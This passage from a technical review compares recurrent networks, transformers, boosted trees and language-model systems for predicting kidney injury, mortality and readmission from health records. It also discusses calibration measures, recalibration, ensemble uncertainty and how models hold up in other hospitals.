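In *Deep-learning-based real-time prediction of acute kidney injury outperforms human predictive performance*, Rank, Pfahringer and colleagues (2020) compared an RNN with doctors, using data from patients who had heart or chest surgery at a specialist centre in Berlin. Every 15 minutes, the network used 96 routine measurements and facts about a patient to estimate whether they would develop moderate or severe kidney injury in the week after the operation.

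For each of 350 test patients, the researchers chose one moment during the stay. Physicians saw the data up to that point as graphs, much as in an electronic chart, and estimated the probability of kidney injury. There were seven physicians, each with at least a year's experience in cardiothoracic intensive care. The network's AUROC was 0.90 and the physicians' was 0.75. At a threshold of 50%, the network identified 85% of the kidney injuries and the physicians 59%, with nearly the same specificity (84% and 83%).

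The physicians did almost as well as the network when the injury was two to six hours away, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.88. At 24 to 48 hours, the physicians' AUROC was 0.72 and the network's was 0.89. Each time window included only about 60 patients, but the pattern is encouraging because a warning a day ahead leaves more time to act.

The main caveat is that Rank and colleagues balanced the test set so that half the patients developed kidney injury. In a second test set, with a more realistic rate of 10%, the network's AUROC was 0.85. The physicians did not assess that set, so nobody knows how large the gap between them and the network would have been.

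Balancing also makes the alarms look much more reliable. The table applies the sensitivities and specificities from the comparison to 1,000 patients, of whom 100 develop kidney injury:

| | Injuries caught | False alarms | PPV at 10% | PPV in the balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 85 | 144 | 37% | 84% |
| Physicians | 59 | 154 | 28% | 78% |

The network would still do better, but nearly two thirds of its alarms would be false.

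The balanced set may also have put the physicians at a disadvantage, because half the patients in it had a kidney injury and the physicians were used to a much lower rate. As one would expect, Rank and colleagues found that the physicians systematically underestimated the risk. This cannot explain the whole gap, because lowering every estimate by the same amount leaves the AUROC unchanged. The physicians also worked from graphs, without examining or talking to the patients, and none was a kidney specialist. The study therefore shows that the network used the recorded data better than these physicians did, which is a narrower finding than its title suggests.

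The network's accuracy seems to have depended more on access to many measurements than on any single one. The full network had an AUROC of 0.89 across all its predictions, compared with 0.81 for a version that used only creatinine. A version without creatinine or the kidney-function estimate derived from it also reached 0.89, probably because other measurements, such as urea, carry much the same information.

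Rank and colleagues also compared their result with published risk scores based on logistic regression, which had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.85. Those scores came from other hospitals and used slightly different definitions of kidney injury. The best of them matched the network's result at the realistic rate of 10%, so this comparison is weak evidence that a neural network was necessary.

### When the order of events matters

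How much an RNN gains over a simpler model depends on how well the simpler model's inputs summarize the patient's history. Suppose one patient's creatinine results are 1.0, 1.4 and 2.0, and another's are 2.0, 1.4 and 1.0. The first patient is getting worse and the second is recovering. Both have the same average, minimum, maximum and number of tests, so a logistic regression that receives only these summaries gives both the same risk. An RNN can tell them apart, but so can the logistic regression if it also receives the latest value or the slope.

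Summaries of a patient's history work best when an expert knows in advance which ones matter, as with creatinine. They also work when risk builds up over time. Knowing that a patient is 70 and has had diabetes and high blood pressure for years may be enough to estimate the chance of heart disease. A sequence model is more useful when the meaning of one event depends on an earlier one. For example, a low white-cell count is expected a week after chemotherapy but alarming in a patient who hasn't had any, and nobody can list every such combination by hand.

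Results on readmission are also mixed. Ayala Solares, Raimondi and colleagues (2019), in a review also called *Deep Learning for Electronic Health Records*, cite a test of Deepr, a non-recurrent network that scans the record for short runs of codes. Its AUROC for unplanned readmission was 0.800 within three months and 0.819 within six. Logistic regression on code counts, which ignore the order of the codes, reached 0.797 and 0.811, so order added almost nothing in that test. In the DeepCare study of patients with diabetes, by contrast, a random forest had an F-score of 71.4%, more than four points below even the ordinary LSTM.

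Ayala Solares and colleagues also compared four neural networks on British primary-care records, using them to predict emergency admission and heart failure. The data covered 4.3 million patients and 284 million visits between 1985 and 2014. Half of the patients had at least 30 visits, so the networks had long histories to use. The networks included the recurrent RETAIN and two designs that do not explicitly model time. The researchers concluded that sequential designs such as RNNs "may be more suitable" for such records. Because the comparison included only neural networks, it is stronger evidence for modelling time within deep learning than for choosing deep learning over simpler methods.

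Public benchmarks test different models on the same patients with the same scoring. On the MIMIC-III benchmark, LSTMs predicted death in the hospital better than a logistic regression with hand-made summaries, but only by about 0.01 to 0.02 in AUROC. On HiRID-ICU, which uses data from a Swiss intensive-care unit, boosted trees with hand-made features matched or beat the deep networks. In tests with YAIB, which covers several intensive-care databases, the choice of database, patients and data preparation often affected the score more than the kind of model did.

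A June 2026 study shows how much the answer can vary between outcomes in the same patients. In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues trained a transformer on repeated blood tests from people with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer at a Munich hospital to predict complications over the next two years. They gave XGBoost and logistic regression the same laboratory data as a table, without the sequence.

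| Complication | Transformer AUROC | Better of the two simpler models |
|---|---|---|
| Myelodysplastic syndrome (a bone-marrow disorder) | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Fungal infection | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Death from any cause | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Bacterial infection | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Metastatic disease | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Kidney disease | 0.74 | 0.74 |

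Using the sequence did not improve predictions of kidney disease. The most important input was the estimated filtration rate, a standard measure of kidney function that a logistic regression can use directly. The largest gain, for myelodysplastic syndrome, is the least certain because the test data contained only 21 cases. Among the myeloma patients, the transformer's AUROC for this disorder was 0.50, no better than chance. The gain for fungal infection is more convincing, though the test set had only 390 patients. In most of the other rows, the simpler models came within 0.05.

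### Have transformers overtaken them?

In a transformer, information from an early visit does not have to survive many updates of a hidden state, which should help most with long records. Rayas and colleagues tested both kinds of network on MIMIC in 2026, together with StageNet, an LSTM that models stages of disease, and two networks that link patients, visits and codes in a graph. One of these, MiGHT-EHR, was their own. The scores are AUROCs:

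| Model | Death, MIMIC-III | Death, MIMIC-IV | Readmission, MIMIC-III | Readmission, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Transformer | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| StageNet | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| MulT-EHR (graph) | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| MiGHT-EHR (graph) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The GRU and the transformer are nearly tied in three of the four columns. The transformer leads only for death on MIMIC-IV, the larger dataset, where patients average 2.4 visits compared with 1.3 on MIMIC-III. Even on MIMIC-IV, most histories are too short to test the transformer's main advantage. StageNet has a more elaborate design than the GRU but does no better overall.

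The large lead of MiGHT-EHR needs more caution. Its graph links each visit only forward to the next, to keep information about the patient's future from reaching earlier visits. But the links between a patient and their visits run both ways, so information about a later admission could pass to the patient and then to an earlier visit. This takes two steps, which the network's two layers allow. When the task is to predict readmission, that information reveals the answer, so part of the lead comes from leakage unless something else blocks this route. The paper also gives two very different AUROCs for readmission on MIMIC-IV, 0.84 in its main results and 0.97 alongside its calibration results.

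### Why new models look better in their own papers

Researchers who propose a new model spend months adjusting it but usually run the older models with standard settings. A GRU is an easy choice for comparison because the code is freely available. Rayas and colleagues describe the settings of their own network in detail but do not describe any comparable tuning of the GRU. This practice can distort the results even when everyone acts in good faith. If a new design did not beat the older models, researchers would probably leave it unpublished or keep adjusting it until it did.

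RETAIN shows the effect. In its own paper, it beat logistic regression at predicting heart failure by 0.08 in AUROC, but it only roughly matched logistic regression when other researchers later used it as a baseline for their own network, which combined recurrence with Deepr's kind of scanning. Ayala Solares and colleagues report that on those researchers' heart-failure data, the new network scored 0.729, RETAIN 0.668 and logistic regression 0.650. On a diabetes task, the new network scored 0.943, RETAIN 0.767 and logistic regression 0.790. The datasets differed from the one in RETAIN's own paper, which may explain part of the drop.

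Scores from different papers can't be compared fairly, because the share of cases counted as deaths can differ widely even when the papers use the same database. In the MIMIC-IV data that Rayas and colleagues used, about 1.6% of the test visits counted as deaths, compared with 38% in another 2026 study of mortality prediction on MIMIC-IV.

### Language models and generated futures

That other study, *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jeon, Ko and colleagues, 2026), describes TRACER, a system that uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini to predict death and readmission. Before the model answers, TRACER gives it passages from the patient's notes, chains of related diagnoses from a medical knowledge graph, and the records of similar patients.

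On MIMIC-III, TRACER identified 71% of the patients who died and StageNet only 19%. The macro F1, which averages the F-scores for patients who died and patients who survived, was 0.82 for TRACER and 0.56 for StageNet. When Jeon and colleagues removed the collected evidence, the language model identified only 22% of the patients who died, and its macro F1 fell to 0.64. Nearly all of the improvement in identifying these patients therefore came from the added evidence, much of which StageNet did not have. The language model still matters somewhat, since replacing GPT-4o-mini with OpenAI's stronger o3 raised the full system's macro F1 to 0.84. Today's models are stronger than o3.

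Part of StageNet's low sensitivity may also come from the alarm threshold. When only 11% of patients die, a network rarely predicts a risk above 50%, so a 50% threshold misses most deaths even if the network ranks patients well. On MIMIC-IV, where 38% of the selected patients died, the difference in macro F1 was half as large (0.88 for TRACER and 0.75 for StageNet). An AUROC would show whether TRACER also ranks patients better, but the main comparison uses only measures that depend on the threshold.

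Generative record models apply the method behind language models to patient records. They learn to predict the next event in millions of patient histories, and can then generate possible futures one event at a time. If 30 of 100 generated futures include a readmission, the estimated risk is 30%. Well-known examples are ETHOS, Delphi-2M and CoMET (from the record-software company Epic), all of which use transformers. Recurrent networks can also be used this way. *Doctor AI* used one to predict the next visit, and G-Net uses them to simulate patients step by step. The practical advantage is that one trained model can estimate the risk of many outcomes, whereas Rajkomar and colleagues trained new models for each outcome, hospital and time of prediction.

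Simple methods can still match larger models on some tasks. Lübberstedt and colleagues note that in CoMET's own evaluation, XGBoost predicted new cases of uncommon diseases about as well as CoMET-L, a version of the generative model. They add that models like CoMET need richly coded records, which not every hospital has, and convert laboratory values into a limited set of categories.

State-space models such as Mamba return to something close to recurrence. Mamba keeps a running state, and each new input affects how much of the old state it keeps, much as in a GRU. Its update has no nonlinear squashing function between one state and the next, so a computer can process a whole sequence in parallel during training instead of one step at a time. This makes it practical to train on very long records. Neither Rayas and colleagues nor Jeon and colleagues included a state-space model in their main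 comparisons. A fair test against a GRU would need equal tuning of both models and longer patient histories than MIMIC's.

### Where recurrent networks still make sense

An RNN suits monitoring because each update takes the same amount of work, however long the patient's record is. When a new blood pressure reading arrives, the network updates its hidden state and can then discard the reading. Rank and colleagues' network, which revises its prediction every 15 minutes for up to a week, is a typical example. A standard transformer keeps its earlier inputs, or numbers computed from them, and compares each new input with all of them, so each update takes more work as the record grows.

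An RNN is also faster than a system like TRACER, which took 88 seconds to make a prediction, including 60 seconds collecting evidence. Once trained, Rajkomar and colleagues' models needed a few milliseconds per patient. That difference will matter to a hospital that wants to update the risk of several hundred patients every few minutes, but it may not matter to a clinic that makes one prediction at discharge.

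A small dataset is not by itself a strong reason to choose a recurrent network. Rank and colleagues' recurrent network did well with 2,224 training admissions, but each admission contained thousands of measurements. Lübberstedt and colleagues trained a transformer on 3,125 patients, so transformers do not always need millions of records. With few patients and only a handful of visits each, logistic regression or boosted trees are the better starting point. A recurrent network justifies the extra work only if it beats them on the same data when all the models are tuned with equal care.

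## Can the predicted probabilities be taken at face value?

Most of the comparisons so far used the AUROC, which depends only on how a model ranks patients. A model can rank patients well and still give every one of them the wrong risk. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91, but doctors who relied on the new figures would advise against the more extensive operation even for women who almost certainly had cancer.

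A nurse who has time to visit only five patients just needs the model to rank them correctly, but a doctor who acts above a certain risk needs the probabilities themselves to be accurate. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the doctor's threshold should be based on the harms and benefits of acting. For the ADNEX tumour model it is often 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour. In general, a threshold of t accepts up to (1 − t)/t false alarms per true alarm. If a model overstates the risk, patients are exposed to more false alarms than the threshold was meant to allow.

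### Measuring calibration

Suppose that a network sorts 1,000 patients into three risk groups:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Predicted events | Actual events | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 16 | 24 | 3% |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 18 | 12% |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 76 | 62 | 6.2% |

A calibration plot shows the predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal. Here the lowest group lies slightly above the diagonal and the other two below it, so the network underestimates low risks and overestimates higher ones. Real networks give almost every patient a different predicted risk, so researchers group similar predictions into bins or fit a smooth curve.

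The simplest check compares totals. The network predicted 76 events and 62 occurred, an observed-to-predicted ratio of 0.82. The calibration intercept expresses the same error in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted risk. It is the amount to add to every prediction's log-odds so that the predicted total matches the observed one. Here it is −0.29, and the negative value means the predicted risks are too high on average.

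The calibration slope shows whether the predictions are too extreme. To find it, researchers fit a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the log-odds of the network's prediction. The ideal slope is 1, and a slope below 1 means high predictions are too high and low ones too low. The slope here is 0.69.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. The network's score of 0.054 means little by itself. Predicting the average risk of 6.2% for every patient would score 0.058, and predicting each group's true rate would score 0.051. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well a model separates patients who have the event from those who don't.

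The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between prediction and reality, weighted by the number of patients in each bin:

```
ECE = sum over bins of (share of patients) × |observed rate − predicted risk|
    = 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.20
    = 0.03
```

An ECE of 0.03 sounds small. But an alarm set at 50% would sound only for the 50 patients in the top group, whose risk the network overstates by half. A 50% threshold accepts at most one false alarm per true alarm, and these patients produce 30 false alarms and 20 true ones. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit that takes this into account:

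```
net benefit = (true alarms − false alarms × t/(1 − t)) / patients
            = (20 − 30 × 1) / 1,000
            = −0.01
```

The result is negative, so acting on these alarms would do more harm than having no alarm, even though the network's AUROC is 0.74.

The ECE also ignores whether predictions are too high or too low, although *LiST* (2026) describes a signed version that keeps the direction. A useless model can have a low ECE. If 3% of patients have the event, a model that gives everyone a risk of 0% has an ECE of 0.03, and one that gives everyone a risk of 3% has an ECE of zero. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the event rate, the AUROC and a calibration plot.

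### Where the errors come from

Overfitting is one common cause of overconfident predictions. Suppose a network gives a risk of 90% to a training patient who has the event. Raising this to 99% cuts the cross-entropy error for that patient from 0.105 to 0.010. A network that already ranks its training patients correctly can therefore keep reducing its training error by pushing predictions towards 0 and 1. Some of its confident predictions for new patients will then be wrong, and the calibration slope falls below 1.

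Other training choices can shift all the probabilities. For example, giving rare events extra weight makes predicted risks too high. A change in the event rate has a similar effect. If 10% of the patients a network learned from had the event, and only 5% of its new patients do, a predicted risk of 20% should be about 11%, assuming nothing else has changed.

Some outputs were not meant as separate probabilities, such as the softmax scores that Choi and colleagues used to rank diagnoses in *Doctor AI*. A score of 33% could mean that a diagnosis is one of three that are all certain to appear at the next visit, or that it has a one-in-three chance of appearing. More training can't remove this ambiguity, but a separate sigmoid output for each group of codes would.

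### What recalibration can repair

Researchers can correct many of these errors without retraining the network. The two most common methods adjust the log-odds of each prediction:

```
temperature scaling:  new log-odds = old log-odds / T
Platt scaling:        new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds
```

They choose T, or a and b, to fit the outcomes of patients outside both the training and final test sets. A temperature T above 1 moves every prediction towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves it away. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes Platt scaling as a logistic regression on the model's raw outputs. As long as b is positive, neither method changes how patients rank on a single risk, so the AUROC stays the same.

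In the example with 1,000 patients, Platt scaling changes the predictions of 2%, 20% and 60% to about 2.8%, 14% and 36%. These are much closer to the true rates of 3%, 12% and 40%, and the ECE falls from 0.03 to 0.006. (The real improvement would be smaller, because this calculation fits and tests the correction on the same patients.)

Temperature scaling barely helps in this case. The predictions for the lowest group have to move towards 50%, those for the middle group away from it, and those for the top group across it, which no single temperature can do. The best temperature, about 1.06, leaves the top group at 59% and raises the middle group's predicted risk, which was already too high, to 21%.

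A poorly chosen temperature can also cause errors. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) reports a simulation in which the researchers knew every patient's true risk. The model TabICLv2 has a fixed temperature of 0.9. With 3,000 patients and an event rate of 3%, its average predicted risk was about a fifth too low. A temperature below 1 moves predictions away from 50%, which lowers almost all of them when an event is rare. TabPFN-3.5, a similar model with a temperature of 1, did not show this error with the same number of patients.

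Recalibration can't add information to a prediction. Suppose a network predicts a 20% risk for two groups of equal size: older patients whose true risk is 30% and younger patients whose true risk is 10%. The 20% prediction is perfectly calibrated overall, and neither temperature scaling nor Platt scaling can separate the two groups. A correction would need to take age into account.

More flexible corrections can fix more kinds of error, but *LiST* warns that they are more likely to overfit the calibration data. Hospitals that adopt a network from elsewhere often have few recorded events to calibrate it with. *Calibration-First Cross-Cohort Multimodal Temporal Learning for Transferable Asthma-Risk Forecasting* (Ahmed, 2026) proposes a compromise for recurrent networks that forecast asthma attacks. The method keeps each new group's correction close to a shared one unless the data strongly support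 a difference. Ahmed has tested it only on partly simulated data.

### How well calibrated are recent networks?

*ReTAMamba* (Kim and Park, 2026) compared several kinds of model on the eICU database. The models predicted death in the hospital from data on the first 48 hours in intensive care.

| Model | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.781 | 0.248 | 0.175 |
| GRU-D | 0.783 | 0.254 | 0.182 |
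| Transformer | 0.784 | 0.257 | 0.183 |
| Mamba | 0.774 | 0.262 | 0.181 |
| XGBoost | 0.764 | 0.351 | 0.233 |
| ReTAMamba | 0.793 | 0.221 | 0.162 |

The differences between the first four models mean little, since the LSTM's ECE had a standard deviation of 0.034 across five training runs. All the scores are poor. If 10% of the patients died, for example, predicting a 10% risk for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.09, about half the LSTM's.

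Kim and Park don't explain the high ECEs. At a death rate of 10%, a model that understated everyone's risk could not have an ECE above 0.10, so the errors must be mainly overestimates. If the LSTM overstated the risk throughout, its average prediction would be about 35%. XGBoost has an even higher ECE, although it is built from decision trees and has no recurrent state or attention. This suggests that the cause lies in the set-up the models share. The most likely candidate is extra weight on deaths during training, but this is a guess, because the paper doesn't mention any such weighting.

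A similar case with better documentation of the set-up makes the guess more plausible. Sadanandan (2026), in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU*, trained a bidirectional LSTM on MIMIC-IV to predict every hour whether a patient would deteriorate within a day. Deterioration followed only 2.8% of the predictions. The training used focal loss, an error measure that reduces the influence of easy cases, and gave deterioration events three times the weight of non-events.

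The network's ECE was 0.213. Its Brier score was 0.076, compared with 0.027 for predicting 2.8% every time. Temperature scaling with a T of 0.26 reduced the ECE to 0.024 and left the AUROC unchanged. This scaling turns a raw prediction of 25% into 1.4%. Sadanandan chose the temperature on the test data, so the corrected ECE is somewhat optimistic. It is also only slightly better than the 0.028 from predicting no risk for anyone. Still, most of the original error came from the scale of the probabilities and was easy to remove.

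Neural networks don't always need such a correction. *INTERVenE* (2026) describes a transformer that predicts kidney problems, abnormal blood sugar and death. The best temperatures for scaling its outputs were between 0.87 and 1.04, so its probabilities were already nearly right. Scaling reduced the average ECE only from 0.016 to 0.013, and made it slightly worse for low blood sugar.

Comparisons of network designs haven't found one that is consistently the best calibrated. Peng, Hobley and colleagues (2026), in *Actionwave*, tested nine designs of about equal size on continuous bedside signals, such as heart tracings and arterial blood pressure. On VitalDB, a collection of surgical records, a bidirectional LSTM had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.036, and the transformer had 0.038. On intensive-care signals from MIMIC-III, a convolutional network had an ECE of 0.138 and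 the transformer 0.206. On emergency-department data, even the best design, a state-space model, had an ECE of 0.245.

The ECE varied much more between datasets than between the LSTM and the transformer on VitalDB. The low ECEs on VitalDB may partly reflect how rare the events were, since the best average AUPRC was only 0.078. Peng and colleagues also note that choosing models by AUROC rewards correct ranking without directly improving the probabilities. When they gave models 60 minutes of signals instead of 10 to predict which patients would need more breathing support, the AUROC rose from 0.575 to 0.593, but the ECE worsened from 0.226 to 0.279.

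### Two hundred networks, one patient

Good calibration is a property of groups, and it doesn't guarantee that an individual's risk is right. Suppose that four groups of 100 patients have these true risks:

| | Abnormal blood test | Normal blood test |
|---|---|---|
| Older patients | 50% | 10% |
| Younger patients | 10% | 10% |

A network that uses only age predicts a 30% risk for older patients and 10% for younger ones. Another that uses only a blood test predicts 30% for patients with an abnormal result and 10% for those with a normal one. Both are perfectly calibrated and have the same AUROC, but for an older patient with a normal test, the first predicts a 30% risk and the second predicts 10%.

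Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, showed how large such disagreements can be. They trained 200 copies of an LSTM on MIMIC-III to predict death in the hospital. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On the test patients, the average AUROC was 0.862 (standard deviation 0.003) and the average ECE was 0.016 (standard deviation 0.004), so there was almost no reason to prefer one copy over another on these scores.

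For some patients, however, the predicted risk of death differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points between copies. Predictions varied less on average for patients who survived. Dusenberry and colleagues then gave each copy its own alarm threshold, set to catch 70% of deaths. The alarm decision was the same across copies for one example patient, but depended on the random seed for another. The seed also affected who benefited from the network, because copies that did better for men tended to do worse for women (a correlation of −0.44).

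Averaging the predictions of several networks (an ensemble) removes much of this chance variation. Here it improved the overall scores only slightly. The averaged predictions of all 200 copies had an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.862 for a typical copy, and the cross-entropy error fell from 0.209 to 0.205.

The spread of the predictions may be more useful than their average. An average of 50% could mean that every copy predicts about 50%, in which case the record probably doesn't contain enough information to determine the outcome. It could also mean that half predict 10% and half predict 90%, in which case the training data don't determine what the network should predict for this kind of patient. A doctor who sees only the average can't tell these cases apart.

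Running 200 networks takes a lot of computation, so Dusenberry and colleagues also tried Bayesian RNNs. These learn a range of plausible values for some or all of their weights instead of a single value for each. Drawing weights from these ranges many times gives many predictions from one trained network. The most promising version on MIMIC-III learned ranges only for the weights in its embedding table. It had 7.2 million parameters, compared with 6.2 million for each of the 200 networks, and its AUROC was nearly the same as the ensemble's (0.861). For the four patients shown in the paper, it produced a spread of predictions similar to the ensemble's.

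This version can show which inputs the uncertainty comes from. Rare words in the clinical notes generally had wider ranges than common ones, as expected when the network has seen few examples. But Bayesian networks didn't clearly give better probabilities. On eICU, the fully Bayesian version had a much lower cross-entropy error than the ensemble on the test patients (0.154 against 0.244), but the two were almost equal on the validation patients (0.138 and 0.144). The paper doesn't explain why the ensemble's error was so much higher on the test patients, so this is weak evidence for the Bayesian method.

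All 200 copies of the network can agree on a wrong risk because they learned from the same records, which may omit something important or come from a period with a higher death rate. An ensemble may therefore still need recalibration. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes that calibrating each network separately before averaging can change the ensemble's output. Checking the final average is safer, since that is the number a doctor would see.

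### How often do studies check?

Many studies don't report calibration. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (Alghoul, Alabid and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI for predicting sepsis and related complications after abdominal surgery. Only nine (20%) analysed calibration, and seven examined net benefit or a similar measure. In the review *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* (June 2026), 31 of 69 studies (45%) analysed calibration, as did 72.5% of the studies in *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* (2026). *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* (2026) found calibration results in only a minority of 26 studies.

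Part of this range arises because reviewers differ in what they count as a calibration result. Alghoul and colleagues didn't accept a goodness-of-fit test alone when more informative measures were available, while the cardiovascular review lists these tests among its calibration results. Such a test gives a single p-value for whether predictions and outcomes differ, but doesn't show the size or direction of the error.

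How often studies assess calibration also varies by type of model. A September 2026 review of AI for antimicrobial resistance, *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, found that 40.7% of abstracts about regression models mentioned calibration, compared with only 2.0% of those about deep learning. Because abstracts leave out a lot, the reviewers also read 80 of the studies in full. Of these, 52.0% of the regression studies assessed calibration, compared with 22.6% of the studies that used ensembles of decision trees.

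None of these reviews gives a separate figure for recurrent networks. But the cardiovascular review includes two such networks whose probabilities researchers had corrected with Platt scaling: a bidirectional GRU with an ECE of 0.022 and an LSTM with an ECE of 0.051.

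## Do they still work in another hospital?

Most of the scores so far come from patients treated at the same hospitals that supplied the training data. External validation, testing a finished model on patients from elsewhere, is rare. Only seven of the 84 studies in Hama's review (8%) tested the model on patients from later years or other places, and only four of those used data from another place.

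Hama also rated 70% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, using the PROBAST checklist. Its 20 questions cover the choice of patients, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. One is whether every input is available when the model is meant to be used. Le and colleagues' treatment network would fail this question because it read diagnosis codes that coders assign after discharge. Most of the 84 studies did well on patients and inputs, but 63% had a high risk of bias in the analysis, mainly because of an imbalance between the numbers of patients and outcomes.

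PROBAST was not designed for deep learning, and Hama considers some of its analysis questions unsuitable for it. The question about the number of outcomes is probably one of them. A common rule for regression requires 10 to 20 events per candidate variable. With the 38,594 codes in *Doctor AI*, 20 events per code would mean more than 770,000 events, and the rule doesn't account for dropout and other protections against overfitting. The 70% is also a rough figure because one reviewer made all the ratings, but the shortage of external tests doesn't depend on the checklist.

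### What changes from one hospital to the next

Even closely related hospitals can differ a lot. In *Real-Time Clinical Decision Support Based on Recurrent Neural Networks*, Kim and colleagues used data from two affiliated Korean hospitals in different regions, with separate record systems. Within two weeks of admission, 5.9% of patients at the first hospital developed acute kidney injury, compared with 3.6% at the second. The first also had twice the share of patients in intensive care and gave more of its patients anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can harm the kidneys.

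Hospitals also order tests for different reasons. Suppose that doctors at one hospital measure lactate only when they suspect sepsis, and 30% of the patients they test turn out to have it. A network trained there can learn to treat a lactate test as a sign of high risk. At a hospital that measures lactate in everyone on admission, the same network would overestimate the risk for almost every patient.

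Two hospitals' records can also use the same label for different things. *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (Cao, 2024) compared patients at American veterans' hospitals with patients at the University of Michigan. The Michigan patients were about 12 years younger on average, but 26% had heart failure on record, compared with 14% of the veterans. Part of the difference may arise because the study identified existing illnesses from the year before admission for the veterans, but from the current stay for the Michigan patients. The Michigan data also had no measurements of central venous pressure, one of the inputs.

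Units are a simpler problem, but a missed conversion can ruin every prediction. A creatinine of 1.0 milligrams per decilitre, the American unit, is about 88 micromoles per litre, the unit many other countries use. A network trained on the American unit but given 88 instead of 1.0 would make its predictions as if healthy kidneys were failing.

Even after units are converted, patients still differ between hospitals. In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested a kidney-injury model from one American health system at five others. They concluded that accuracy is likely to fall because risk factors vary between populations. All five had lower rates of kidney injury than the original system, but three had higher rates of moderate to severe injury.

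### Unchanged, fine-tuned or retrained

Researchers use words like "generalizable" for three different tests:

| Test | What happens to the weights | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Applying the model unchanged | They stay as they are | The new hospital could use the model as it is |
| Fine-tuning | They start at their old values and change with local data | The original training is useful there |
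| Retraining from scratch | They start at random values | The design suits the new hospital's data |

In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) count a test as external validation only if it applies the model unchanged. They distinguish tests in a similar population and setting, which show whether a result can be reproduced, from tests in a deliberately different one. The more the new patients differ from the original ones, the more miscalibration researchers should expect.

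Hama counts *Doctor AI* as one of the four studies that tested a network in another place, but its network was fine-tuned on patients from the new place before the test. Choi and colleagues first trained it on Californian primary-care patients, then continued on MIMIC-II, an earlier version of the Boston intensive-care database. Only 2,695 patients in MIMIC-II had at least two visits, and 405 of them formed the test group. The fine-tuned network did more than 10% better than one trained on the Boston patients alone.

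This is good evidence that a hospital with few patients can benefit from another hospital's data. Choi and colleagues also say the model can be adapted "without losing substantial accuracy", but their experiment can't show this because they didn't test the Californian network on the Boston patients before fine-tuning it.

### Two hospitals in Korea

Kim and colleagues tested their network, which predicts kidney injury within seven days, at a second hospital without changing it. They had trained it on 69,081 patients at the first hospital, and they tested it on 7,675 other patients there and 72,352 at the second.

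| Model and outcome | AUROC, first hospital | AUROC, second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| RNN, any kidney injury | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| XGBoost, any kidney injury | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| RNN, moderate or severe | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| XGBoost, moderate or severe | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Performance drops modestly in another hospital. The RNN's advantage over XGBoost stayed at 0.02 for any kidney injury but fell from 0.03 to 0.01 for moderate or severe injury, so recurrence did not reduce the drop.

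The second hospital was also a fairly easy test, because it is affiliated with the first and the researchers included only patients with a complete set of baseline measurements. They screened 299,491 patients there and kept about a quarter, though they excluded some of the others for different reasons, such as already having kidney injury on the first day. In daily use, many patients would have incomplete records.

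Kim and colleagues then refitted the model on 10% of the second hospital's patients and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy rose to about the level at the first hospital. That 10% was 7,234 people, of whom probably about 260 developed kidney injury.

### The veterans' model in Michigan

Tomašev and colleagues trained their kidney-injury network on data from a population of veterans that was 94% male. It detected 56.0% of episodes in men and 44.8% in women. Other researchers could not test the network itself elsewhere because DeepMind did not release it.

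Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems*, instead rebuilt a related model using gradient-boosted trees, one of the simpler methods in the original study. They couldn't use deep learning because the veterans' computing system lacked the processors for it. Their results are therefore evidence about training on veterans' data, and only indirectly about RNNs. Even among veterans, the rebuilt model had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.89 for DeepMind's boosted trees, which had more than twice as many inputs.

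The researchers trained the model on records from 118 veterans' hospitals, then applied it unchanged to Michigan patients, half of whom were women. Finally, they updated it with Michigan data. In the table, stage 2 means that creatinine has at least doubled, and stage 3 means that it has at least tripled or reached 4.0.

| Outcome within 48 hours | Veterans | Michigan, unchanged | Michigan, updated |
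|---|---|---|---|
| Any kidney injury | 0.820 | 0.847 | 0.852 |
| Stage 2 or worse | 0.774 | 0.655 | 0.818 |
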